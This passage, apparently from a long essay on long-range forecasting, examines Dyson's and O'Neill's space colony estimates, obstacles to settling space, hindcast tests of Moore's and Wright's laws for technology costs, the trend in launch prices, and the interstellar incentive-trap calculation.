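The resemblance is largely assumed, though. Dyson admitted that his asteroid figures describe hopes rather than facts, and he argued that the cost must fall to about $40,000 a head for space settlement to be an important liberating force. He got from $96 billion to $1 million by dividing the cost by 400 for taking fewer people, by 10 for accepting risks that no government would impose, by 5 for avoiding bureaucracy and union rules, and by another 5 for using new technology or salvaged spacecraft. Nobody had tested any of these savings except the one from taking fewer people. Even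 with all of them, the cost would be six years of work per family, near the top of the range in which he thought self-financing breaks down.

Dyson's willingness to accept risk is easier to defend. O'Neill's asteroid ships weighed 2,500 tons, mostly sand to shield the crew from radiation, and Dyson cut this to 50 tons by leaving out the sand. By the radiation figures Tom Murphy uses on Do the Math, two years in open space without shielding would add about 7 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer, whereas about half of the Mayflower's passengers died in their first winter.

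### O'Neill's timetable

O'Neill (1974) first set out his plan in *The Colonization of Space*, three years before Dyson's talk. He proposed pairs of rotating cylinders at L5, a point in the Moon's orbit that is equally far from the Earth and the Moon and where objects stay put with little effort. Rotation would replace gravity, mirrors would bring in sunlight, and colonists would grow food in separate farm cylinders.

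The first colony would house 10,000 people and weigh 500,000 tons. An electromagnetic launcher on the Moon would supply 98% of the material, leaving 10,000 tons to come from Earth. O'Neill put the cost at $30.7 billion in 1972 dollars, slightly less than the Apollo program's $33 billion, and gave what he considered the earliest possible dates:

| Colony | Earliest date | Population |
|---|---|---|
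| Model 1 | 1988 | 10,000 |
| Model 2 | 1996 | 100,000 to 200,000 |
| Model 3 | 2002 | 200,000 to 2 million |
| Model 4 | 2008 | 200,000 to 20 million |

From about 2014 the number of colonies would double every six years, and by about 2050 emigration could be reducing the Earth's population. O'Neill expected that a family of three could buy passage for one or two years' salary, which by Dyson's count is less than a Mormon family paid. That price covered only the fare, since somebody else would have built the colony.

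O'Neill defended the date of 2002 by pointing out that it was 28 years ahead, and that 28 years back was the era of the V-2 rocket, more than a decade before the first satellite. This is the trend version of the argument from past performance, and it takes its rate of progress from an unusual period. NASA's funding had produced the trend, but the agency's share of the US federal budget fell from a peak of over 4% in 1966 to about 1% by 1975.

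Nobody built any of the colonies. O'Neill's dates depended on an early start, so missing them does not show that his engineering was wrong. The estimates were getting worse, however. By 1977 Island One was expected to weigh 3.6 million tons and cost $96 billion, more than double the 1974 cost after inflation. O'Neill also assumed that rockets would carry freight to L5 for $425 a pound in the 1980s and about $100 by 2000, but launch prices stayed far above that. Even at $100 a pound, lifting Dyson's 50 tons to L5 would have cost $10 million, ten times the budget for his asteroid expedition.

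Dyson argued for patience because 128 years passed between Columbus's first voyage and the Mayflower, while European states built ships and trade routes that private settlers could later use. If Yuri Gagarin's flight in 1961 corresponds to Columbus's first voyage, the counterpart of the Mayflower would come in 2089. But Columbus returned in 1493 with seventeen ships and more than a thousand people to found a colony, so the long wait was only for cheap private settlement. In the sixty-five years since Gagarin's flight, nobody has attempted anything comparable to that colony in space.

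### Human presence in space in late 2026

At the start of December 2026, ten people were living in space. Seven were on the International Space Station, where two cargo ships had just delivered nearly nine tons of supplies and equipment (NASA, *Tons of New Science and Supplies Unpacked and Activated Aboard Station*, 2026). The other three were on China's Tiangong station, and three of their colleagues had landed on November 30 (Xinhua, *Shenzhou-23 spaceship returns, marking China's first joint spaceflight with foreign astronaut*, 2026). One of those who stayed, Zhu Yangzhu, is spending a year aboard (People's Daily, *Shenzhou-24 astronauts, including first foreigner, enter China's Tiangong space station*, 2026). By April 2026, 781 people had flown to space, according to the website Who Is In Space.

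Nobody has stood on the Moon since December 1972. Four astronauts flew around it in 2026 on Artemis II, the first people to travel that far since then, and the next two steps of NASA's program have target dates:

- Artemis III will stay in Earth orbit and practice docking with commercial lunar landers. Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026) puts the launch in mid-2027, but Wall (2026), in *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight*, noted that NASA had not announced a firm date.
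- A crewed landing is to follow in 2028, the goal that Beckinger (2026), in *NASA, Partners Accelerate Lander Development for 2028 Moon Missions*, presents on the agency's behalf. NASA will wait for test results before it chooses between landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

China aims to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030. Xinhua's *China steadily advances lunar exploration endeavors* (2026) lists a test flight of the Long March-10 rocket and the first flight of the lander among the remaining steps. *China Presses Forward on Human Moon Landing Before 2030* (David, 2026) describes a plan in which two rockets launch the lander and the crew separately, and two of the three astronauts go down to the surface.

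All of these missions are supplied from Earth, and they are extremely expensive by Dyson's measure. Murphy puts the space station's budget at $2.8 billion a year or more, which is about $400 million for each person aboard. At a wage of $70,000, keeping one person in orbit for a year costs more than 5,000 years of wages, while a permanent place on Island One was supposed to cost 500. The station is a small research laboratory, so a large settlement would surely be cheaper per person, but nobody knows by how much.

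### Air, water and food

Murphy's main objection to the precedent is that earlier migrants had breathable air, drinkable water and edible food everywhere they settled and on the oceans they crossed. He argues in Do the Math's *2025* that continents and other planets have very little in common in practice. An earlier essay, Do the Math's *Why Not Space?*, compares ocean voyages with space travel. A British couple survived 117 days adrift in the open ocean on rain and the fish that gathered around their raft, whereas a person who falls out of a spacecraft without a suit lives for about a minute.

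Dyson's own data support the objection. Most of the Mormons' 3,500 tons consisted of animals, including 2,012 oxen and 983 cows. The animals walked to Utah and ate grass on the way, which helps to explain why moving the cargo cost only $2 a pound. The Plymouth colonists also had help from people who already knew how to live in the region. Tisquantum, a Patuxet man, taught them to plant maize on land that his people had cleared before an epidemic killed most of them. The migrants mostly knew how to farm, build in wood and keep cattle already, and they had somebody to teach them the rest.

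For Dyson, the decisive question was whether a family with two tons of goods per person could reach an asteroid, build a house and a greenhouse, plant seeds in the soil as they found it, and survive. The closest evidence comes from the International Space Station, and it is discouraging. Murphy reports that the station's equipment recycles only 42% to 47% of the crew's oxygen and that the station burns about seven tons of propellant a year just to stay in orbit. He also gives a water recycling rate of 90%, but NASA reported reaching 98% in 2023. The two cargo ships that arrived in late November carried about 1.3 tons per crew member, nearly two-thirds of Dyson's total allowance for each settler. Settlers on an asteroid or Mars might need less, since some of that cargo was scientific equipment and the station has no local soil or ice to use, but they would be much farther from help.

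According to Do the Math, no sealed environment has kept people alive for more than 16 months, and that one was using up its initial supplies. The period matches the first mission at Biosphere 2, a giant greenhouse in Arizona that eight people entered in September 1991. They grew most of their own food, but microbes in the rich soil used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it. The oxygen level fell from about 21% to about 14%, and the managers pumped more in. A second crew left in 1994 after six months. Researchers worked out why the oxygen fell, and two missions are too few to show that a closed habitat is impossible. But nobody has built one that works, even on Earth, where managers could pump in oxygen when the experiment failed.

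### Places on Earth that nobody has settled

If the human habit of spreading were enough to make people settle space, they would presumably have settled the remaining empty parts of the Earth first. In 1974 O'Neill himself compared space exploration to Antarctic exploration, since both consisted of short scientific expeditions that relied entirely on supplies from home. People have wintered at the South Pole every year since 1957, but the stations still import food and fuel. Divers have lived in seabed habitats for weeks at a time with air and food from the surface. Murphy points out that nobody has built apartments on Mount Everest or the ocean floor, although both are far easier to reach than orbit. The test he proposed to the astrophysicist was a self-supporting colony in one of those two places.

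These cases are ambiguous because people have little reason to live in any of these places, and an international ban on mining has also restricted economic development in Antarctica. The empty seabed shows that people do not settle a place merely because they can reach it, but not that they would fail if they tried. This is still a serious problem for the precedent, which is supposed to show that people will settle space. Many of the usual reasons for doing so, such as more room or new resources, also apply to the seabed, and they have not been enough to make people settle there.

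### Technical progress in Australia and Tasmania

The precedent also depends on people continuing to advance technologically after they spread. In *Can Humanity Escape the Earth?*, Widdowson uses Aboriginal Australia as a counterexample. When Europeans arrived, Australia's stone technology had changed little for tens of thousands of years, even though Australians had contact with the outside world through Cape York and could have adopted the bow and arrow. In Tasmania, people lost much of the technology their ancestors had brought from the mainland. Widdowson thinks humanity would still be in the Stone Age if the other continents had sunk after people reached Australia.

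Widdowson's explanation is that technology needs a minimum number of people to sustain it, and that a territory's size limits how many people it can hold. Steve Jobs could not have made an iPhone in an isolated Amazon village of 100 people. Widdowson then asks whether the whole Earth is like a larger Australia, approaching its own ceiling as population growth slows.

His picture of Australia is too static. Aboriginal people were making ground-edge axes more than 40,000 years ago, among the earliest known anywhere, and later built elaborate stone eel traps. Widdowson himself describes continual change in culture and trade, and anthropologists dispute how much Tasmanians lost and why. His narrower point still holds, since an observer in Tasmania would have had thousands of years of evidence against the idea that technology always advances. The record of steady progress comes from the largest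 connected populations, so it may not apply to a small, isolated colony.

Widdowson tentatively concludes that the Earth could support the settlement of space. He considers a target of 10 million people in space by 2040, at a cost of about $55 trillion a year, and compares this with the expected growth in the world's energy supply, which he converts into about $70 trillion a year. The calculation strongly favors settlement because it assumes that all of this growth would go to space, and that $5 billion a year, the low end of the space station's current running cost, could support 1,000 people instead of a handful. At the high end of his range, $10 billion, the cost would be $105 trillion a year. He also says that his confidence comes from a belief that God would not have made so large a universe and confined humanity to one planet.

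### How many people a civilization needs

Charles Stross raises a similar problem about industry. According to Beckstead's notes of their conversation, Stross's figure of a billion people for an industrial civilization covers science, education and care for those who do not work, as well as manufacturing. He found it extremely hard to see how a colony could replace that civilization with fewer than hundreds of thousands of people.

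Dyson's asteroid party has 23 people. The Mayflower colonists could settle with about a hundred because a village could maintain most of the technology of 1620, and ships from England brought the rest. A village workshop cannot make the pumps, seals, sensors and computer chips that a space settlement would need for its air. A small colony can survive if supply ships keep coming, but only as a distant outpost, like the stations in Antarctica. Nobody has measured the minimum population, and Stross's numbers are informed guesses. But they would have to be too high by a factor of thousands for 23 people to be enough.

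Stross also doubted that anyone would pay, since a colony on this scale might take decades or centuries to repay its investors, and few institutions can wait that long. The Plymouth investors had expected to divide the colony's assets after seven years. According to Dyson, O'Neill claimed that Island One would repay its cost in 24 years by selling solar power to Earth. Stross thought that most people who want to settle space have ideological motives, and that people with other ideologies, such as a belief that nature is sacred, might stop them.

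### Frontiers and robots

Robert Zubrin, the founder of the Mars Society, defends the precedent most directly. The title of his essay "The Significance of the Martian Frontier" echoes the historian Frederick Jackson Turner, who argued in 1893 that the open West had made Americans democratic and inventive. Zubrin thinks Mars could do the same for a new society. In an interview with Beckstead, he said that humans have a basic drive to go where they have never gone, and that flesh-and-blood people will eventually live in other solar systems. He estimated that colonizing our own would take anywhere from 10 years to more than 100. He could not think of anything remotely plausible that would show space colonization is impossible.

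A drive to go somewhere new explains expeditions much better than it explains settlements. Thousands of people have climbed Everest, but they didn't stay to live there. Zubrin's better reply is his plan for settlers to make oxygen, water and rocket fuel from Mars's air and ice, as the Mayflower settlers lived off the land in Massachusetts. Between 2021 and 2023, an instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover extracted 122 grams of oxygen from Martian air, enough for one person to breathe for a few hours. This shows that the chemistry works on Mars, but running it for years with equipment that settlers can repair themselves is much harder.

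Another reply is to send machines, as Beckstead suggested to Stross. Stuart Armstrong's plan for launching probes to other galaxies, which drew on work with Anders Sandberg, goes further and sends no people. In the talk already mentioned, Armstrong considered using a human couple with food, data and tools as a self-copying probe. It would weigh hundreds of tons and could multiply only as fast as children grow up. Launching 500-ton payloads to every accessible galaxy would take 11,000 years of the Sun's energy output, while launching the 30-gram machines he prefers would take six hours of it.

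If such machines are possible, they would remove most of the obstacles that Murphy and Stross describe, because machines need no air, food or schools. But this reply doesn't support the argument from migration, which was that people will do in space what people have done before, because no people travel in Armstrong's plan. The plan depends on machines being able to mine raw rock and build copies of themselves from it. The evidence for that comes from biology, automation and progress in AI, not from earlier migrations.

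Zubrin mentioned an intermediate possibility, in which self-replicating robots go first and build a town for the settlers. People would then arrive to find it ready, as O'Neill's colonists would have done, and families would not have to pass Dyson's test of arriving with two tons each and living off what they found. This depends on whether robots can build the town, and the Mayflower's success doesn't show that they can.

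## Technology cost curves, where extrapolation has been tested

O'Neill and Dyson both assumed that reaching space would become far cheaper, but neither had a tested way of forecasting by how much. Researchers, many of them at the Santa Fe Institute and Oxford University, have since worked on that problem for technology in general. They collected price records for dozens of products, from transistors to beer, and checked how well a simple trend line fitted to the earlier prices would have forecast the later ones. This is the most thoroughly tested form of the argument from past performance, and it works fairly well up to about 20 years ahead for technologies that are already getting cheaper.

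### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years, a rise of roughly 40% a year. Researchers now use his name for a broader pattern, in which the cost of a technology falls by about the same percentage every year:

*p*ₜ = *p*₀e^(*μt*)

Here *p*₀ is the initial unit cost, *p*ₜ is the unit cost after *t* years, and *μ* is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the cost is falling. For solar panels, *μ* is about −0.12, which means the cost falls by about 11% a year.

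Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, published a different pattern in 1936, after studying the cost of building airplanes. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

*p* = *p*₀(*z*/*z*₀)^*ω*

Here *z* is cumulative output, *z*₀ its starting value and *ω* a negative number. An *ω* of −0.33 means cost falls by about 20% each time cumulative output doubles, which is the traditional figure. Ford's Model T followed the law quite well, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010). In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues estimated an *ω* of −0.38 for solar panels, a fall of 23% per doubling.

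If Moore's law is right, a technology will get cheaper with time, but if Wright's law describes a cause, somebody has to build more units. Past data can rarely show which law is right, because the two give the same formula when cumulative output grows steadily. If output grows at a rate *r*, so that *z* = *z*₀e^(*rt*), Wright's formula becomes *p* = *p*₀e^(*ωrt*), which is Moore's formula with *μ* = *ωr*. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and the solar figures fit. Cumulative output grew at a rate of 0.318, and multiplying that by the *ω* of −0.38 gives −0.121, the rate that Lafond and colleagues found when they measured the yearly fall in cost directly.

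### The hindcasts

Researchers can test both laws by hindcasting if the record is long enough. They fit each law using only the data up to some past year, forecast the following years, and compare the forecasts with what happened.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six formulas for forecasting costs on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of unbroken data on cost and production. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. A formula that relates cost to each year's output rather than the cumulative total did worse over short periods. Another, proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, combines Wright's law with Moore's. With such short records, its extra parameter mostly fitted noise, so it matched past data well but made such large and erratic errors on unseen data that Nagy and colleagues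 dropped it from the comparison.

As a demonstration, one study used solar data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from household solar systems. Its forecast for 2020 was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, with a typical range of error from 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 it was 2 cents, with a range from 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of the range was 4 times the bottom for 2020 and about 27 times the bottom for 2030.

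Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, concentrated on Moore's law and the size of its forecasting errors. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Using only six years of data for each forecast let them make 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for horizons of 20 years or less. The errors grew with the horizon almost exactly as their theory predicted. There was some sign that progress beyond about 11 years was slower than forecast, but few records were long enough to test this.

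Lafond and colleagues then repeated the exercise with Wright's law on 51 technologies and found it only slightly better than Moore's. Their comparison gave Wright's law an advantage, because it used manufacturers' actual later output, which a real forecaster would have to predict. An earlier test, published by Alberth in 2008, had found Wright's law far better than Moore's.

In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolyzers, the machines that make hydrogen from water. Most later costs of solar, wind and batteries were within the 95% range of the earlier forecasts. Electrolyzer forecasts were less accurate because the record was short and erratic, but their ranges were also wider.

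### Comparisons with experts

Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections, from nine teams of energy and climate modelers, of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, the cost fell by 80%, compared with 23% at the average projected rate. A forecast that other researchers made in 2010 using Wright's law was much closer than any of the projections.

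This comparison isn't quite fair, because the modelers describe their projections as scenarios rather than forecasts, and because solar power, the most famous success among energy technologies, favors any method that extends a falling trend. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) ran a broader test in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, covering six energy technologies whose future costs experts had earlier been asked to estimate. Forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws came closer to the actual costs of 2019 than the experts' estimates did, and the experts tended to give narrower ranges. But every method underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies, probably because government policies and market forces had changed the energy sector in ways the earlier data did not reflect.

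Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts that for several decades underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three. The advantage of extrapolation is that forecasters can measure its past errors and allow for them, which is hard to do with expert opinion.

Researchers have also tested extrapolation on technology's performance as well as its cost. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a forecast fitted to the number of transistors on processors from 1970 to 2014. The counts for 2014 to 2018 all fell inside its predicted range, though this should have been an easy test, since the forecast extended a 44-year record by only four years.

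Forecasting costs with Wright's law requires a forecast of output, and more recent work has turned to forecasting output. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond 2025) reviews a decade of research on cost curves and sets out what remains to be done. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort 2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis, identifies biases in the usual way of fitting S-curves to the spread of a technology and develops a forecasting method meant to do better.

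### How the error grows with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond's rule for the size of the error is the part of this work that matters most for forecasts over centuries. It can be derived in a few steps.

1. Let *y* be the natural logarithm of the cost. Each year *y* changes by a constant trend *μ* plus a random shock *n*, so *y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ. The shocks are independent of one another and have standard deviation *K*. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Every shock is permanent, so one unusually good year lowers the cost in all later years.
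2. The forecaster doesn't know *μ* and estimates it as the average of the last *m* yearly changes. Each change has variance *K*², so their average has variance *K*²/*m*.
3. To forecast *τ* years ahead, the forecaster adds *τ* times the estimated trend to today's *y*. This multiplies any mistake in the trend by *τ*, and its variance by *τ*², which gives *K*²*τ*²/*m*.
4. Meanwhile *τ* new shocks will occur that nobody can foresee. Their variances add up to *K*²*τ*.
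5. The new shocks are independent of the old ones from which the forecaster estimated the trend, so the total variance is the sum:

variance of the error = *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

If the forecaster also has to estimate *K*, the variance is a little larger, by about 5% for 40 years of data.

Future shocks contribute *τ* to the bracket and error in the estimated trend contributes *τ*²/*m*, so the two are equal when the horizon *τ* is as long as the record *m*, and the trend error matters more at longer horizons. Good and bad years tend to offset each other, so the uncertainty from shocks grows slowly, whereas a trend that is wrong by half a percentage point adds the same error every year.

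With 40 years of data and a horizon of 40 years, the bracket is 40 + 40 = 80, and the standard deviation is 8.9*K*. With the same data and a horizon of 200 years, the bracket is 200 + 1,000 = 1,200, and the standard deviation is 34.6*K*. The table gives the resulting ranges for a technology with *K* = 0.15, about the value for solar panels. A factor of 14 means that in 95% of cases the actual cost should fall between one-fourteenth of the central forecast and 14 times it.

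| Horizon | *τ* + *τ*²/40 | Share due to the trend | 95% range, independent shocks | 95% range, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 12.5 | 20% | factor of 3 | factor of 4 |
| 40 years | 80 | 50% | factor of 14 | factor of 36 |
| 100 years | 350 | 71% | factor of 245 | factor of 1,900 |
| 200 years | 1,200 | 83% | factor of 26,000 | factor of 1.2 million |

The last column allows for correlation between one year's shock and the next, which the simple rule leaves out. Good years tended to follow good years in the data, and Farmer and Lafond could match the errors they observed only by assuming that this correlation was fairly strong. It nearly doubles the variance. Starting from a 2013 price of $0.82 per watt, their corrected forecast gave a 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. With independent shocks, the chance would have been about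 1%.

Even the wider ranges are too narrow at long horizons, because the calculation assumes that *μ* never changes. Solar's trend in that forecast was −0.10, which over 200 years takes the price from $0.82 per watt to less than two billionths of a dollar. The top of the widest range in the table is still only about a fifth of a cent. The cost of glass, metal and delivery would stop the fall long before then. The rule gives the uncertainty if the process that produced the trend continues, and leaves out the possibility of a regime change, in which the process itself changes. Farmer and Lafond found several such breaks in their data, but these were too few and too small to spoil the forecasts over 20 years, and nobody has tested what happens over 200.

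### The price of reaching orbit

Launch prices stayed high for decades and then fell sharply. Orbital Radar's *How Much Does It Cost to Launch a Rocket?* puts the cost of reaching low Earth orbit during those decades at roughly $10,000 to $54,000 per kilogram. The top figure is for the Space Shuttle, which NASA designed to be reusable to make launches cheap. Contrary Research's *Breaking down the orbital launch market* quotes figures from SpaceX's 2026 IPO filing, which puts NASA's historical average at about $18,500 per kilogram, the first version of Falcon 9 at about $2,700, and Falcon Heavy at about $1,400.

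Much of the drop in launch prices came from a cheaper rocket, built by a new company, before reuse had saved anything. The drop is usually credited to reusable boosters, but Falcon 9 first flew in 2010, and SpaceX did not land a booster until December 2015 or reuse one until March 2017. By then it was already selling launches for about $62 million, or $2,700 per kilogram for the 22.8 tonnes that the rocket can lift. The first Falcon 9s carried less than half that load, so this figure understates their price per kilogram.

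Since then SpaceX has reused boosters routinely, but the price has gone up. By February 2026 the company had landed boosters 576 times, and the list price of a standard Falcon 9 launch was $74 million, up from $70 million in 2025, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX’s Tuesday twilight Falcon 9 rocket launch sends 29 Starlink satellites* (2026). General inflation since 2017 has slightly exceeded the price increase, so the real price has fallen by perhaps 10% in nine years, whereas solar panel prices fell that much in one year.

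Reuse has probably reduced what a launch costs SpaceX, but the company has little reason to pass the saving on, since as of July 2025 it was launching 84% of all mass sent to orbit. The gap between price and cost can also distort cost databases, because many of their entries are prices, used in place of costs that manufacturers keep secret.

A forecast for the next rocket, Starship, needs even more care because most of the published figures are targets. The table lists each kind of figure separately.

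| Launch | Dollars per kilogram | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle | 54,000 | Cost to the US government |
| Historical average | 18,500 | NASA benchmark quoted by SpaceX |
| Falcon 9, shared launch | 7,000 | List price for each kilogram after the first 50 |
| Falcon 9, whole rocket, booster recovered | 4,200 | 2026 list price divided by about 17.5 tonnes |
| Falcon 9, whole rocket, booster discarded | 3,200 | 2026 list price divided by 22.8 tonnes |
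| Starship, contract with Voyager Technologies | 600 | Agreed price divided by 150 tonnes, not yet flown |
| Starship, SpaceX's aim | 185 or less | Promise |

Nobody pays the price in the discarded-booster row, because it is based on the $74 million that SpaceX charges when it expects to recover the booster. The $1,400 per kilogram for Falcon Heavy has the same flaw, because it divides the price of a launch with recovered boosters by a payload that the rocket can lift only if it discards them. Small customers pay much more per kilogram than either figure. New Space Economy, a website, reports a minimum charge of $350,000 for a shared launch, so a 10-kilogram satellite costs $35,000 per kilogram to launch.

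Okafor (2026), in *Voyager's 10-K Accidentally Disclosed the Most Important Number in Space Economics*, found the contract price for Starship, $90 million for one launch, in Voyager's annual report. A contract price is better evidence than a company's claim, but $600 per kilogram assumes a full load of 150 tonnes. The lowest row applies SpaceX's claim that Starship could cut the cost of reaching orbit by 99% or more to the historical average. The result is close to the $100 a pound, or $220 per kilogram, that O'Neill expected by 2000, although his dollars were worth several times as much. New Space Economy points out that Elon Musk's figures for Starship are what a launch would cost SpaceX, not prices for customers, and that they depend on frequent flights of a fully reusable rocket. Kasaboski (2026), in *SpaceX’s Starship*, a consultant's report on the satellite industry from July, predicted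 that the rocket would affect launch prices less than the industry expected.

Neither law would have forecast launch prices well. In 2009, a forecaster would have had 40 years of roughly flat prices averaging $18,500. If those prices were as noisy as solar prices, the corrected error rule would have given a 95% range for 2019 of about $4,600 to $75,000, and Falcon 9's price was well below that. The noise in launch prices may have been larger, and some Russian rockets had sold for much less than the average, so a careful buyer would have been less surprised than this range implies. But someone who projected the drop forward from 2017 would have forecast prices that were too low.

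Wright's law traditionally assumes that costs fall 20% with each doubling of cumulative output. At that rate, cutting launch costs from $3,200 to $200 per kilogram would take more than 12 doublings, or about 5,500 times as much as the world has launched so far. SpaceX hopes to reach $200 much sooner by replacing its rocket with a new design. That might work, as it did with Falcon 9, but it would be a second break in the record, and the forecast rests on engineering plans rather than on any trend.

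### What the tests leave out

In 2009 a launch price series would probably have been left out of Farmer and Lafond's test. They removed 13 of their 66 technologies because the data showed no clear improvement. Among them were crude oil, corn, gasoline and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. Removing them is reasonable in a study of improving technologies, but Farmer and Lafond chose which to remove using each technology's whole record, including the years that the hindcasts were meant to predict. A forecaster in the middle of that record could not have known which trends would last. The published accuracy therefore applies to trends that held up well enough to remain in the sample.

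The data had also been filtered earlier, because the researchers took them mostly from published studies of cost curves, which tend to cover products that got cheaper. Nagy and colleagues also required at least ten years of cost and production figures without a gap, which excludes most things that companies tried and gave up. Lafond and colleagues warn that the sample is probably strongly biased for this reason. According to Way and colleagues, the vast majority of technologies show no long-run fall in cost after inflation. The oil industry has used carbon capture commercially for 50 years, and it is no cheaper than when it started. So the tests are a reason to trust an existing downward cost trend for a while, but they provide no evidence that a technology without one, such as a sealed habitat that feeds its occupants, will develop one.

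Cost floors also make extrapolation harder. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of electricity from coal, and the price of coal, after inflation, is about what it was in 1890. If that continues, coal power would still cost 40% of what it does now even if all its other costs fell to zero. Better efficiency could lower the floor, but even reaching two-thirds of the theoretical limit would only halve the fuel needed, whereas the cost of solar panels halves in about seven and a half years.

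A forecaster can calculate a floor like this one from known inputs, but guessed floors have often proved too high. Energy modelers often assumed minimum costs for solar power, and actual costs repeatedly fell below them. For rockets, the known floor is far below current prices, since Musk has put the propellant for a Falcon 9 launch at around $200,000, or about $11 per kilogram of payload. The cost of propellant will not limit the fall in launch prices for a long time, so future prices depend on design, competition and how many launches people buy.

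That last dependence is the most serious for long-range forecasts. Solar output grew by 44% a year for 30 years because governments and then private buyers kept paying for more of it. Economists have not established how much of the fall in cost that output caused, since lower prices also lead people to buy more. If output matters, the two laws agree only while output keeps growing exponentially, and no industry's output can do that forever.

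If yearly solar panel production stayed at its current level, cumulative production would double in about three years, but the next doubling would take six more years and the one after that about thirteen. After 200 years, cumulative production would be about 65 times today's. A panel would then cost a fifth of what it does now under Wright's law, and about one 30-billionth under Moore's law with the trend that Lafond and colleagues measured. Yet the two laws were almost equally accurate in the hindcasts by Nagy and colleagues and by Lafond and colleagues.

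## Speed records and the date of the first interstellar probe

Some forecasters extrapolate top speeds over centuries to estimate when it will make sense to send a probe to another star, much as technology researchers extrapolate costs over 20 years. Voyager 1, the fastest craft leaving the solar system, travels at about 17 kilometers per second. At that speed, a probe would take about 76,000 years to reach Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, 4.3 light-years away. If speeds keep rising, a faster probe launched later would overtake it. In A. E. van Vogt's story "Far Centaurus" (1944), a crew reaches Alpha Centauri after 500 years and finds that people who left later have already settled it.

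### The wait calculation

Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this problem the incentive trap and calculated the best time to leave. He assumed that speed doubles every *h* years. If the trip takes *τ*₀ years at today's speed, a craft that leaves after a wait of *t* years needs only *τ*₀·2^(−*t*/*h*) years. The total time from now until arrival is

*T* = *t* + *τ*₀·2^(−*t*/*h*)

Each year of waiting adds a year to the first term and shortens the second. While the trip is very long, waiting saves far more than a year. The saving shrinks as speeds rise, and the total is smallest where its derivative is zero:

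1 − (*τ*₀ ln 2/*h*)·2^(−*t*/*h*) = 0

This rearranges to *τ*₀·2^(−*t*/*h*) = *h*/ln 2. The left side is the length of the trip for a craft that leaves at the best moment, so that trip always takes *h*/ln 2 years, whatever the distance or today's speed. The best wait is *t* = *h*·log₂(*τ*₀ ln 2/*h*). If the trip already takes less than *h*/ln 2 years, the formula gives a negative wait, and waiting only delays arrival. With a doubling time of 15 years, speed grows by about 4.7% a year and *h*/ln 2 is about 22 years. One more year of growth shortens a 22-year trip by about a year, so waiting that year no longer makes the craft arrive sooner.

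Kennedy's example was Barnard's Star, six light-years away. He assumed a doubling time of 100 years and a trip that would take 12,000 years if launched immediately. The formula gives a wait of 638 years and a trip of 144. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's own figures as 635 and 145. According to Centauri Dreams, he also considered waiting 690 years for a 100-year trip. That would take 790 years in all, only about ten more than the best plan, so misjudging the launch date by half a century adds little to the total.

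The starting point is generous, because a 12,000-year trip requires 150 kilometers per second. Starting from Voyager 1's speed would add about 310 years.

Kennedy's growth rate of 1.4% a year does not match his doubling time, since anything growing at that rate doubles in about 50 years. He probably meant growth in energy or in the economy. A craft's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so if the available energy doubles every 50 years, speed doubles every 100, which is growth of about 0.7% a year.

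The idea has had several names. Marc Millis calls it the "incessant obsolescence postulate" in *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011), which estimates the date of the first missions from energy rather than speed.

### Heller's 211 years of records

Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, plotted the historical top speeds of trains, cars, planes and rockets and drew a line between two of the points to get his growth rate. One was Richard Trevithick's steam locomotive of 1804, which moved at about one meter per second, and the other was Voyager 1, which moved at 17,000 meters per second in 2015. Speed therefore rose 17,000-fold in 211 years, which is about 14 doublings, or one every 15 years. The yearly growth rate is 17,000^(1/211) − 1, or 4.72%.

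Speed cannot go on doubling near the speed of light, so Heller let the probe's kinetic energy grow instead. At low speeds, 4.72% growth in speed corresponds to about 9.7% growth in energy. He kept the energy growing at that rate and calculated the speed from the relativistic formula

*v* = *c*√(1 − (*Mc*²/(*Mc*² + *E*))²)

where *M* is the probe's mass, *E* its kinetic energy and *c* the speed of light. As *E* increases, *v* approaches *c* but never reaches it.

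The correction is small for nearby stars. Heller considered a 10-gram probe that could already reach Alpha Centauri in 100 years, for which the simple formula gives a best wait of 33.1 years and the corrected one 32.8. By then the probe could travel at 19.6% of the speed of light, and Heller got the same speed whatever starting point he tried. Once a probe can go that fast, waiting for a better one only delays arrival at Alpha Centauri. The correction is larger for a star ten light-years away, where it lowers the best launch speed from 46% of the speed of light to 40%.

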